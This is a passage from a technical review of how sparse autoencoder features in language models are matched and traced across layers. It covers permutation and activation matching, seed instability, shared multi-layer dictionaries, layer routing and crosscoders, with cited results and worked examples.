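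The results depend heavily on depth. Almost no pairs in the early layers were labelled "SAME", and the number began to rise only after layer 10. The matching score was also low in the early layers, though not zero. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to unequal sparsity. The SAEs they used for layers 0 to 4 have an L0 of 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125, so a typical token activates more than twice as many latents at layer 2 as at layer 3, and many of the layer 2 latents can't have an active partner. Choosing SAEs with more similar L0 improved the reconstruction of the next layer. But unequal sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because L0 is already steady at 68 to 73 from layer 5 to layer 9, before the number of "SAME" pairs starts to rise. Balagansky and colleagues also suggest that early latents respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions hard to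 compare.

Another test used the matched latents to replace a layer. The researchers encoded the vector at layer $t$, reordered the latents according to the permutation, and decoded them with the SAE of layer $t+1$, so that the model skipped the computation in between. From layer 10 onwards, this increased prediction loss only slightly on ordinary web text.

The low loss is limited evidence for the matches, because a baseline with no matching did nearly as well or better. The baseline decodes the latents with layer $t$'s own decoder and passes the result on as if it came from layer $t+1$. Folded matching did worse than this baseline in the early layers and caught up only in the later ones. A low loss therefore mostly reflects how well transformers tolerate a missing middle layer, which Lad and colleagues had found by deleting layers.

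To follow latents over longer distances, SAE Match composes permutations. If latent 12 at layer 10 matches latent 40 at layer 11, which matches latent 7 at layer 12, then latent 12 is taken to match latent 7. In matrix form,

$$P^{(A \to C)} \approx P^{(B \to C)} P^{(A \to B)}.$$

Matched latents had noticeably similar descriptions for about five layers. Composed permutations worked adequately between nearby layers, but did worse than directly computed ones between layers further apart.

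### Matching by activations

Latents can also be matched by running text through the model and recording which ones fire together. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 small in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, with 24,576 latents at each of 12 layers. They compared about six billion pairs of latents in adjacent layers on 10 million tokens. For each pair, they computed three measures of overlap and the correlation between the two latents' activations. One overlap measure, necessity, is the share of tokens activating the later latent that also activated the earlier one. Another, sufficiency, is the share of tokens activating the earlier latent that also activated the later one.

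They counted a latent as passed through if it had a correlation of at least 0.95 with some latent at the next layer. One chain of latents about the word "panic" ran from layer 0 to layer 5 with correlations of at least 0.96 at every step. But by this standard, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and around 80% did so in the later layers. They chose the threshold by checking where pairs of descriptions stopped seeming equivalent. It is strict, so a latent that "disappears" may still correlate fairly strongly with one at the next layer.

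Alternatively, the next layer may still contain the feature, and its SAE may have missed it. Balcells and colleagues checked this by projecting the next SAE's reconstruction error onto the direction of the lost latent, and found no sign of the feature there. But this check only covers the old direction, so it would miss a feature whose direction had changed, or one that the next SAE had spread over several latents.

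They had also tried decoder cosines but dropped them after unpromising early results. Laptev and colleagues, working on Gemma 2 2B, came to the opposite view and built a method on cosines because these need no data. They take a latent from a layer's output and find its nearest neighbour in each of three other dictionaries, trained on the previous layer's output, the attention output and the MLP output. A close neighbour only in the previous layer's dictionary suggests that the feature was carried over. If the only close neighbour is in the MLP or attention dictionary, the feature is probably new. If there are close neighbours in both places, the layer has probably modified an existing feature. Repeating this layer by layer gives a flow graph.

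One flow graph about particle physics includes a layer 7 latent for measurements in that field. This latent has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with a latent for the MLP's output, which is about datasets and classification, and only 0.3 with its predecessor at layer 6, which is about detecting dark matter.

Two experiments support these links. Latents with a high cosine to a neighbour were more likely to be active together with it. When Laptev and colleagues subtracted the nearest predecessor from the model's activations, they deactivated the target latent more often than when they subtracted a random choice from the five nearest. But many targets stayed active even after every matched predecessor was removed, so the graphs miss some of the causes. Correlations also only weakly predicted how much removing one latent changed another in the ablations of Balcells and colleagues. Flow graphs can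 also help choose latents for steering across several layers at once.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*. Their own method describes each latent by the contexts in which it fires most strongly, weighted by firing strength. It represents the contexts of both latents by activation vectors from the same layer, then computes how far one set would have to move to become the other. This is a form of activation matching that counts similar contexts as well as identical ones. The table shows the percentage of matches that a language model judged similar. "Stepwise" matches are composed from matches between adjacent layers.

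| Model and layers | Decoder cosine | Cosine, stepwise | SAE Match | SAE Match, stepwise | Contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 66 | – | 56 | – | 68 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 20 | 8 | 22 | 7 | 23 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 12 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 20 | – | 17 | – | 59 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 34 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 35 |

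On GPT-2, matching features by simple cosine works almost as well as matching them by context, and all methods do badly between layers that are far apart. Chaining matches across layers makes this worse. If each step is right 66% of the time and errors are independent, six steps in a row are right about 8% of the time, which agrees with the table's result for layers 5 to 11.

The large gap on Gemma 2 needs careful interpretation, partly because the SAEs there were trained on MLP outputs, while those on GPT-2 were trained on the residual stream. An MLP's output contains only what that layer adds, so there is less reason to expect the same direction in two layers. The latents may well fire in similar contexts but write along different directions, as Lindsey and colleagues suspected of MLP layers. The judge also read descriptions based on the tokens that activate each latent, which is close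 to the evidence the context method uses. When Cao and colleagues substituted matched latents for one another in the model, the prediction loss hardly differed between the methods.

The decoder cosine is therefore a sensible first choice for adjacent layers of the residual stream. Drift makes it unreliable for layers that are farther apart. For those, a researcher could first fit a rotation between the layers, as Gangloff did for concept vectors, or compare features by their activations instead.

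### Latents without a single partner

A permutation pairs every latent with another, even if it has no true counterpart. If half of 24,576 latents are new at some layer, the solver still returns 24,576 pairs, and over 12,000 of them are meaningless. A threshold on cosine similarity can remove many of these pairs, but it can't fix other errors caused by the one-to-one rule.

Balcells and colleagues found several patterns that break the one-to-one matching a permutation assumes. A latent at layer 2 that responds to "evidence" in law, economics and science leads to one at layer 4 that specialises in evidence in court. If other latents at layer 4 cover the remaining senses, a permutation can link only one of the layer 4 latents to the original. Latents can also merge. Two latents at layer 0, one for organisations with "Life" in their name and one for terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life",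 both feed a general latent for "Life" at layer 1. In other cases, the later latent fires only when both earlier ones do. For example, a latent for Baltic countries and one for certain place names combine into a latent for Estonia.

Nearest-neighbour matching lets several latents share a partner, which handles merging. Laptev and colleagues found that it reconstructed layer 15 from layer 14 better than the best permutation. Nearest-neighbour matching still compares latents in pairs, so it can't represent a target that depends on a combination of latents. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) instead looks for triples made up of a latent already present in the stream, a latent for the layer's update, and the target latent they lead to. It accepts a triple only if removing the update changes the target by at least two of the target's standard deviations.

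All these methods cluster latents after the dictionaries are finished, whereas crosscoders build the clustering into training.

### Training noise

A failed match can also come from the SAEs themselves. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same MLP of Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order but different random seeds for the initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. The figure was 30% for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

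Separate training runs can produce different dictionaries because the training loss has many local minima. Gradient descent ends up in one near its starting point, and dictionaries with similar losses can divide up the activations differently. Larger dictionaries agreed less across runs, while longer training increased agreement. Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings that were missing from the other run's dictionary.

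The match rate between layers should therefore be compared with the match rate between SAEs trained on the same layer, not with 100%. Suppose a share $s$ of latents recurs when the SAE is retrained at the same layer, and a share $p$ of features persists to the next layer. If the two are unrelated, the expected match rate between layers is about $ps$. With $s = 0.42$, a match rate of 30% would mean that about 71% of features persist. Without the retrained SAE for comparison, 30% would look like evidence that most features vanish.

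Paulo and Belrose think the good matches in SAE Match probably depend on a shared seed. The Gemma Scope team told them that all its SAEs started from the same one. However, Balagansky and colleagues found that pairing latents by dictionary position gave a high error, so a shared seed doesn't simply keep latents in the same order. Settling the question would require repeating the matching with a different seed at each layer.

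The stability of latents also depends on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents met the same strict criterion at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was close to the reference throughout. SAEs at two layers can therefore both reconstruct well without having latents stable enough to match.

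Even at 5 million tokens, encoder and decoder matching picked the same partner for 67% of latents, so agreement between the two is weak evidence by itself. One published pair has an alignment below 0.2, yet both latents are number 2782 in their dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the runs shared their initial weights, which suggests that a matching algorithm can pair latents because of shared initialisation as well as shared features.

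Some latents are much less stable than others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared. Many appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and few fell in between. The unstable latents fired less often, mostly on word fragments, punctuation and similar tokens, and removing them worsened the reconstruction only slightly.

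These latents didn't recur individually, but the subspaces they spanned largely did, with different axes in different runs. When such a latent has no match at the next layer, comparing whole subspaces may show that nothing has disappeared. One-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same result between seeds, but this doesn't show that one-to-one matching works across layers, because retraining at a single layer involves no real merging or new computation.

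### The dominant direction and the most important latents

Delisle and Tan found that in many models, the latents that matter most to the model are less stable than latents chosen at random. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. This happens because massive activations create a dominant direction that an SAE can build in many ways.

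If the dominant direction is (1, 0, 0), one run may learn the decoder vectors (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), which add up to it, while another may learn (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87). Both pairs reconstruct the direction exactly, but any vector from the first run has a cosine of only 0.25 with any vector from the second. Removing one latent of a pair also does great damage, because the other latent's sideways part, perpendicular to the dominant direction, no longer cancels. In the four models where Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways parts, doing so reproduced 88 to 100% of the average damage.

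TopK training does not favor a single aligned latent over the pair, as long as the pair fits within the allowed number of active latents. A penalty on the size of activations does, because the pair needs a total activation of 2 and one aligned latent needs only 1. Adding such a penalty raised agreement among the top 50 latents in GPT-2 from 6% to 95% and changed L0 and reconstruction error by less than 1%. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also raised agreement among the top 50, from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% across the affected models.

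Matching across layers can mislead researchers, depending on how they choose which latents to follow. The latents that share the dominant direction make up only about 1% of the dictionary, so they hardly affect a random sample. But someone who ranks latents by importance and looks for the top ones at the next layer may select almost only these latents, and would then mistake an arbitrary choice made in training for a change in the network. The problem is smaller in Gemma 2, where agreement among the top 50 latents was 87% in the 2B version and 92% in the 9B version. Even with the dominant direction removed, agreement over all latents remained between 44 and 68%, so a comparison between layers still needs a baseline from an SAE retrained at the same layer.

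## One dictionary applied to every layer

If every layer uses the same dictionary, latents don't need to be matched across layers, because latent 500, for example, has the same direction in every layer. This relies on each feature keeping its direction from layer to layer, which separately trained SAEs don't require. If a feature's direction changes, a shared dictionary needs a second latent for it, as in case (a).

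### Sparse coding on BERT

Yun and colleagues fitted their dictionary for all of BERT's layers without an encoder. For each batch of vectors, they used an iterative solver to find the non-negative coefficients that minimise the squared error plus an L1 penalty. They then adjusted the directions slightly to fit those coefficients better. They gave frequent words less weight so that words like "the" and "a" would not dominate the dictionary.

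The average of an entry's 1,000 largest coefficients at each layer shows where in the network the entry appears. These averages change smoothly with depth. Entries that peak early usually capture the sense of a single word, while entries that peak later capture patterns across a phrase. Unit conversions made up none of the unit-conversion entry's 200 strongest examples at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. For an entry that captures African names, the share of matching examples was already 99% at layer 4.

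Yun and colleagues concluded from the smooth curves that the network carries an early feature all the way to the end, with gradually decreasing weight. The curves don't fully support this conclusion, because the 1,000 largest coefficients can come from different tokens at each layer. An entry could have a smooth curve even if the tokens it fired on at layer 3 were all different from those it fired on at layer 9.

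### The multi-layer SAE

The multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues replaces the solver with an encoder, which is not given the layer a vector came from. All layers share the encoder as well as the decoder, so the direction that detects a feature also has to stay the same across layers. TopK keeps 32 latents for each vector, and a token in a 12-layer model gets 12 separate codes, one per layer.

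The inputs need normalising because the vectors grow with depth. In GPT-2 XL they grow nearly fivefold between layers 5 and 41, so the same relative error would count almost 25 times as much at layer 41 in an ordinary squared-error loss. Lawson and colleagues therefore scale the error and also standardise each vector to zero mean and unit variance before encoding it.

They had first tried joining a token's vectors from all layers into one long input, but dropped this design because it gives each token a single code for the whole network, which leaves no layer-by-layer activity to study.

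With 64 latents per dimension of the residual stream, the shared dictionary reconstructed activations well in five Pythia models, leaving 8 to 11% of the variance unexplained. Replacing one layer's activations with their reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.40 to 0.57. The dictionary left more variance unexplained in two other models. It left 21% in Gemma 2 2B, with a loss increase of 1.48, and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B, with a loss increase of 0.35.

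For three of the Pythia models, Lawson and colleagues also trained a separate SAE of the same size on each layer. Each of these performed best on its own layer, and the multi-layer SAE performed about as well at every layer as the SAE trained on that layer. (They left out the last layer, whose vectors mainly encode the next-token prediction.) One dictionary can therefore replace many of the same size, which greatly reduces the number of latents to interpret. Training takes no less compute, because the multi-layer SAE processes as many vectors as all the single-layer SAEs together.

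A large dictionary can reconstruct activations well even if a feature's direction changes between layers, because it can use extra latents to represent the different directions. To find out whether latents persist across layers, we have to look at which layers each latent is active in.

### Two ways to be active at several layers

A latent can be active at several layers because it persists on each token, or because it appears at different layers on different tokens. Lawson and colleagues separate these with a calculation about a randomly drawn layer. Choose a latent $J$ at random, then a token $T$ on which that latent is active somewhere, then a layer $L$ with probability proportional to the latent's activation there:

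$$P(L=\ell \mid T=t, J=j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}.$$

According to the law of total variance, the variance of a quantity equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group means. Grouping first by latent and then by token gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(L) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J,T)]}_{W} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[L \mid J,T] \mid J)\big]}_{M} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[L \mid J])}_{D}.$$

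$W$ is the spread of a latent's activity over layers within one token. $M$ is how far its average layer moves from token to token, and $D$ is how much latents differ in their usual depth. The two ratios are

$$R_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{W+M}{W+M+D}, \qquad R_{\text{token}} = \frac{W}{W+M}.$$

If a latent fires only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 8 on another, its activation on each token has no spread across layers, so $W = 0$. The tokens' average layers are 2 and 8, and their mean is 5, so $M = (3^2 + 3^2)/2 = 9$. If this were the only latent, $D$ would be 0, the pooled ratio would be 100% and the token ratio would be 0%.

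A latent that fires equally at layers 2 and 8 on both tokens has $W = 9$ and $M = 0$, so both ratios are 100%. Its activity summed over the two tokens is the same as the first latent's. If one latent fires only at layer 2 and another fires only at layer 8, then $D = 9$ and the other terms are 0, so the pooled ratio is 0%. Joining separate single-layer dictionaries into one would produce this result if each latent never fired outside its own layer.

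### Short bursts at varying depths

In the trained SAEs, the pooled ratio was between 54 and 88% and generally rose with model size. The token ratio was only about 1 to 10%. Most latents are active at many depths over a large sample of text, but on any one token each is active in a narrow range of layers.

Lawson and colleagues had expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on. If a latent in a 24-layer model switched on at a random layer for each token and kept the same strength through the last layer, the average variance within a token would be 16.9 and the variance of the token means would be 12.0. The token ratio would then be 59%, far above the measured values.

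The measured ratios could come from latents that fire at several adjacent layers, or from a mixture of long and short runs. If a latent fires equally at six adjacent layers out of 24, and the run is equally likely to start at any layer where it fits, the variance within a token is $(6^2-1)/12 = 2.9$. The variance of the means across the 19 possible positions is $(19^2-1)/12 = 30$, so the token ratio is 9%. With runs of three layers, it is 1.6%. On the one prompt that Lawson and colleagues plotted, a large share of latents were active at a single layer.

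The high pooled ratio is also weaker evidence of sharing than it looks, because it measures only activity, not meaning. A latent that merges two unrelated features, as in case (b), would raise the pooled ratio just as a real shared feature would. Comparing a latent's strongest examples at each layer, as Yun and colleagues did, would help distinguish them.

How widely latents appear to spread across layers also depends on the measure. With larger dictionaries the pooled ratio rises, but the number of layers at which a latent is often active falls, and so does the entropy of its distribution over layers. A latent active at layers 0 and 5 has a larger variance than one active at layers 2, 3 and 4, even though it is active at fewer layers.

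### Drift or competition

Lawson and colleagues consider representation drift a major obstacle to finding persistent features. If features changed direction across layers and the SAE learned a separate latent for each stage, many latents should have similar latents in the dictionary. The two latents in case (a), for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.5. But in the Pythia models, the average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was only 0.18 to 0.28. The researchers also built an artificial dictionary of noisy copies, which had a clear excess of pairs with similarities near 0.5, while the trained SAEs had few such pairs. Moderate changes in direction therefore can't explain most of the short bursts, but larger changes or features that really are short-lived could.

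TopK may cause some of the rest, because whether it keeps a latent also depends on the other latents. Suppose TopK keeps two latents, and the encoder gives A, B and C the values 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2 at layer 5, so A and B are active. If C rises to 1.8 at layer 6 and falls back at layer 7, B switches off and on again although its value never changed. Normalisation adds to this effect, because a constant feature shrinks relative to the growing vector and can drop out of the top 32.

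The token ratio is sensitive to such cases because it gives equal weight to every token on which a latent is active, however weak the activation. A token on which a latent only just makes the top 32 at a single layer has zero spread, yet it counts as much as a token on which the latent fires strongly at ten layers.

In one result that fits this explanation, Lawson and colleagues found that activity spread over more layers, at least up to a point, when they allowed more active latents per vector. But raising the limit changes what the SAE learns as well as which latents are kept, so this doesn't settle how large the effect of competition is. A more direct test would be to check the encoder's values before TopK. If a latent's value is just below the cutoff at the neighbouring layers, competition has cut its activity short, while a value near zero would mean that the feature is gone or has changed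 direction.

### Aligning the layers first

If drift is the problem, mapping all layers into similar coordinates before encoding should help. Lawson and colleagues did this with the tuned lens, the trained map that takes each layer's vectors to the space of the final layer. For layer $\ell$, with lens weights $W_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$, the SAE encodes and reconstructs

$$x' = x + W_\ell x + b_\ell,$$

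and the inverse map, $\hat{x} = (I + W_\ell)^{-1}(\hat{x}' - b_\ell)$, returns the reconstruction to the layer's own coordinates.

| Model | Unexplained variance, standard | Unexplained variance, tuned lens | Loss increase, standard | Loss increase, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.097 | 0.030 | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.432 | −0.080 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.414 | 0.827 |

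The unexplained variance fell for all three models, but the two columns measure error in different coordinates, so their values are not directly comparable. The prediction losses are comparable, and they fell for the two smaller models but doubled for the largest.

The lens also did not clearly increase sharing. The pooled ratio dropped to between 37 and 41% at every dictionary size. The token ratio rose, but this could happen without any latent lasting longer, because its denominator is $W + M$. Multiplying the two ratios gives $W/\mathrm{Var}(L)$, the share of all variance that comes from spread within tokens. If the pooled ratio fell from 60% to 40% and the token ratio rose from 5% to 7.5%, for example, this share would stay at 3%. The plots for a single prompt showed only a modest increase in activity across layers.

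This result counts against the idea that drift keeps latents from persisting, but the tuned lens can map a feature directly to its later consequences, so it does more than change coordinates. A rotation fitted between layers, like the one Gangloff used for concept vectors, would be a cleaner test.

### One SAE per group of layers

A compromise is to share a dictionary only among layers that resemble one another. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, define the distance between two layers as the angle between their vectors for the same token, divided by 180 degrees and averaged over 10 million tokens. They start with each layer in its own group and repeatedly merge the two closest groups, where the distance between groups is that between their most dissimilar layers. They use the smallest number of groups for which the largest distance within each group, averaged over the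 groups, is below 0.2, or 36 degrees.

With all layers in a single group, the largest distance is 0.45 to 0.48, so vectors from the two most dissimilar layers are nearly perpendicular. The threshold gives six groups for Pythia 160M: layers 1–2, 3, 4–5, 6–7, 8–9 and 10–11. The last layer keeps its own SAE. Each SAE trains on a billion vectors, however many layers its group contains, so the saving comes from training fewer SAEs.

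The table compares this method with two alternatives that use the same amount of compute: equal-sized groups of adjacent layers, and a smaller separate SAE for every layer. The loss increase is a percentage of the model's original loss.

| Model | Groups | Compute saved | Unexplained variance: clustered / equal / small | Loss increase (%): clustered / equal / small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 6 | 42.5% | 0.108 / 0.114 / 0.115 | 6.01 / 5.40 / 7.37 |
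| Pythia 410M | 9 | 53.3% | 0.138 / 0.145 / 0.146 | 5.94 / 6.01 / 7.10 |
| Pythia 1B | 6 | 53.7% | 0.182 / 0.189 / 0.188 | 6.43 / 6.63 / 8.10 |

Compared with full-sized SAEs for every layer, clustered groups leave about 0.015 more of the variance unexplained and add about 0.6 percentage points to the loss increase. Their latents were about as easy for a language model to explain, though the test covered only 64 latents per SAE. For the same compute, grouping layers works better than shrinking the dictionaries, especially on prediction loss. Choosing the groups by clustering adds much less benefit. Equal-sized groups raised the loss by a similar amount, and by less for Pythia 160M, so a researcher could pair adjacent layers without computing angles.

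The threshold of 0.2 may not carry over to other models, since Ghilardi and colleagues chose it from the results on these three. Angles between whole vectors can also fail to show that individual features have changed direction, and very large activations can dominate the angles.

A single SAE for all layers performed worst in these tests, which seems to conflict with the good results of the multi-layer SAE. The training budgets explain at least part of the difference. The single SAE was trained on a billion vectors from 11 layers, or about 90 million per layer, whereas Lawson and colleagues used a billion per layer and a dictionary four times as large relative to the model. Sharing one SAE across the whole network may therefore work well only when training it takes as much compute as training a separate SAE for each layer.

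Grouping layers removes some of the matching needed to trace features, but in Pythia 160M a researcher would still have to match latents at the five boundaries between groups. Inside a group, latents tend to peak at one layer and spread to its neighbours, more so in the larger models.

### Choosing one layer per token

RouteSAE, introduced in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, trains one SAE on several layers but uses only one layer's vector for each token. A small router selects the layer. It sums the token's vectors from all candidate layers and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix to get a score for each layer. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities $p_i$. The router selects the layer $i^*$ with the highest probability, and the SAE reconstructs $p_{i^*}x_{i^*}$, where $x_{i^*}$ is the token's vector at that layer. Multiplying by the probability allows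 the router to be trained on the reconstruction error, which would not be possible if it only selected a layer.

RouteSAE takes little compute because it uses one SAE, one vector per token and a router with fewer than 20,000 weights. The tests compared RouteSAE, trained on layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with SAEs trained on layer 11 alone. With 64 active latents, RouteSAE found 22.5% more interpretable features, and GPT-4o rated a sample of them 22.3% higher for interpretability. Its normalised reconstruction error was slightly worse, at about 0.18 against 0.15 for a TopK SAE, although errors on different mixtures of layers are hard to compare.

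These gains may not come from the router. A control that weighted all layers equally sometimes found even more features, though its count fell faster as the number of active latents rose. The training objective is also a poor guide to which layer matters. A layer that is easy to reconstruct lowers the loss whether or not it is informative. A small $p_{i^*}$ also lowers the loss, since halving it cuts the squared error to a quarter at the same relative accuracy.

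When Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) later retrained RouteSAE on the same model and range of layers for *ScopeSAE*, the router picked one layer 99.4% of the time. RouteSAE found 2,784 interpretable features, slightly fewer than the 2,916 of an ordinary TopK SAE. The original paper had reported high routing weights for both the shallow and the deep candidate layers. Both findings can be true if those weights are average probabilities. With nine layers, a router that always gives one layer 0.2 and the others 0.1 has widely spread weights but makes the same choice every time. Zeng and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but a router that almost always picks the same layer would explain why the extra features disappeared.

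Zeng and colleagues' method, ScopeSAE, uses the gradient to estimate which layer's vector has the largest effect on the next-token prediction, and chooses that layer. It found 5,319 interpretable features but left about 24% of the variance unexplained, against 13% for TopK. Putting its reconstructions back into the model lowered the prediction loss by 0.20. The tuned-lens SAE for Pythia 160M had already shown a smaller version of this effect, although Zeng and colleagues believed it was new.

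Neither method can show whether a latent persists across layers, because the SAE never receives the same token at two layers. In ScopeSAE, 87 of 100 sampled latents drew all their examples from a single layer, whereas latents in the multi-layer SAE spread widely across layers in the pooled data. The selection rule alone could produce this difference. If it always takes a certain kind of token from layer 9, a latent for those tokens will look like a layer 9 latent even if it would also fire at layers 7 and 8.

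## Crosscoders: one activation with a separate direction at each layer

Unlike RouteSAE and ScopeSAE, a crosscoder receives a token's vectors from all layers at once and describes them with one set of activations. Each latent also has a separate direction at each layer, so a feature whose direction changes with depth, as in case (a), needs only one latent.

### The encoder, the decoders and the loss

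In the basic version by Lindsey and colleagues, every layer has its own encoder matrix and its own decoder matrix. For a token with vectors $h_\ell$,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{h}_\ell = W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder sums the contributions from all layers before applying the ReLU. In case (a), a feature of strength 2 gives the vectors (2, 0) at layer 1 and (1, 1.73) at layer 2. With encoder vectors (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.433), each layer contributes 1 and the latent's activation is 2. The decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866) then reproduce both layers exactly. An encoder that read only layer 1, along (1, 0), would give the same result, so a latent can write to many layers while reading from only one.

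Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert h_\ell - \hat{h}_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_{\ell} \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert,$$

where $d_i^\ell$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$. Lindsey and colleagues normalise each layer's activations separately beforehand, so that every layer has a similar weight in the error.

Apart from the penalty, the crosscoder is an ordinary SAE on the concatenated vectors of all layers. An ordinary SAE would weight each feature's activation by the length of its concatenated decoder vector, $\sqrt{\sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert^2}$. The crosscoder instead uses the sum of the lengths of the feature's decoder vectors at each layer, and this affects which features it finds.

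### What the penalty rewards

Suppose a feature of strength 1 persists through four layers. A single latent with a decoder vector of length 1 at each layer has a summed length of 4 and a joined length of 2. Four latents that each cover one layer have a total length of 4 by either measure. The summed penalty counts every layer at which a latent writes, so merging the four latents into one leaves it unchanged. Merging them halves the joined penalty.

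Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum partly because it makes a crosscoder's loss comparable with the total loss of separate SAEs, which the discount would prevent. The sum also helps to find features specific to one layer. They acknowledge that the joined length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of latents active across the whole model.

The two penalties also treat weak contributions differently. Suppose a feature has strength 3 at one layer and 0.4 at another, with $\lambda = 1$. The summed penalty reduces each contribution by $\lambda/2$, but not below zero, which leaves 2.5 and 0, so the latent disappears from the second layer. The joined penalty shortens the whole vector (3, 0.4) by $\lambda/2$ and keeps its proportions, which leaves 2.5 and 0.33. A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research series, describes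 the same contrast for crosscoders that compare two models, where summing the lengths encourages latents that belong to only one model.

Some of those latents are artefacts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of two versions of Gemma 2 2B, the base model and the chat model. The summed penalty produced 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model, and most of them were misleading. Sometimes the penalty shrank the base model's decoder vector to zero even though it was useful. In other cases the crosscoder split a shared concept into one latent for each model, which incurs no more penalty than a single shared latent. A crosscoder with BatchTopK, which puts no direct penalty on decoder lengths, largely avoided both problems.

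The loss has the same form across layers as across models, so a crosscoder with the summed penalty could make a fading feature seem to stop early, or split a persistent feature into several copies. The choice of norm may matter less in related designs. Hansen tried summed lengths while training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how much L0 varied between layers.

### Features built or kept by several layers

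Lindsey and colleagues had two reasons to expect that one latent could usefully cover many layers. The first is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers compute one feature roughly in parallel. Leaving out attention, two consecutive MLPs $M_1$ and $M_2$ change the stream from $h$ to

$$h + M_1(h) + M_2\big(h + M_1(h)\big).$$

If the output of $M_1$ hardly affects what $M_2$ computes, this is close to $h + M_1(h) + M_2(h)$, which is what a single MLP layer with the neurons of both would produce. The model can then split one step of a computation between the two layers, which Lindsey and colleagues consider natural when a model has more layers than the computation has steps. If $M_1$ writes 60% of a feature and $M_2$ writes the other 40%, separate dictionaries for the two MLP outputs would each contain only part of it. A dictionary trained on both outputs can represent the feature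 with one latent, just as an ordinary SAE combines several neurons of one layer.

The other reason is that features persist across layers. In a hypothetical five-layer network where features 1 and 2 jointly produce feature 3, separate SAEs need 13 latents and a crosscoder needs three. In a diagram of the 13 latents, ten arrows only show a feature carrying over to the next layer, and four show MLPs computing feature 3 from the other two features at two stages. A diagram of the three latents needs only two arrows, from features 1 and 2 to feature 3. But the basic crosscoder can't provide those arrows, because its latents read from all layers, including later ones, and so have no position in the order of computation.

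### The 18-layer experiment

To find out how much real models share between layers, Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on the residual streams of all the layers in an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs, one per layer. They tried many dictionary sizes and training lengths, and chose the best size for each compute budget.

| Comparison | Result for the crosscoder |
|---|---|
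| Loss at the same total number of latents | Substantially lower |
| Compute needed for the same loss | About twice as much, at large budgets |
| Reconstruction error against L0 for the whole model | Far fewer active latents for a similar error |

These results are compatible because a crosscoder latent takes more compute than an SAE latent. It has an encoder vector and a decoder vector at each of the 18 layers, so a crosscoder with 10,000 latents takes as much compute per token as 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each, or 180,000 in total. Comparing the methods at the same total number of latents therefore favours the crosscoder, which then uses 18 times as much compute. At equal compute, the SAEs have 18 times as many latents in total.

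If no two layers shared any features, the crosscoder would have to divide its latents among the layers. It would then do about as well as SAEs with the same total number of latents, but use 18 times the compute. The measured factor is about two, so sharing makes up for most of the extra compute.

A crosscoder is sparser because its L0 counts a persistent feature only once. But the loss penalizes that feature at every layer in both methods, so a crosscoder can use far fewer active features to describe the whole model without having a lower loss for the same compute.

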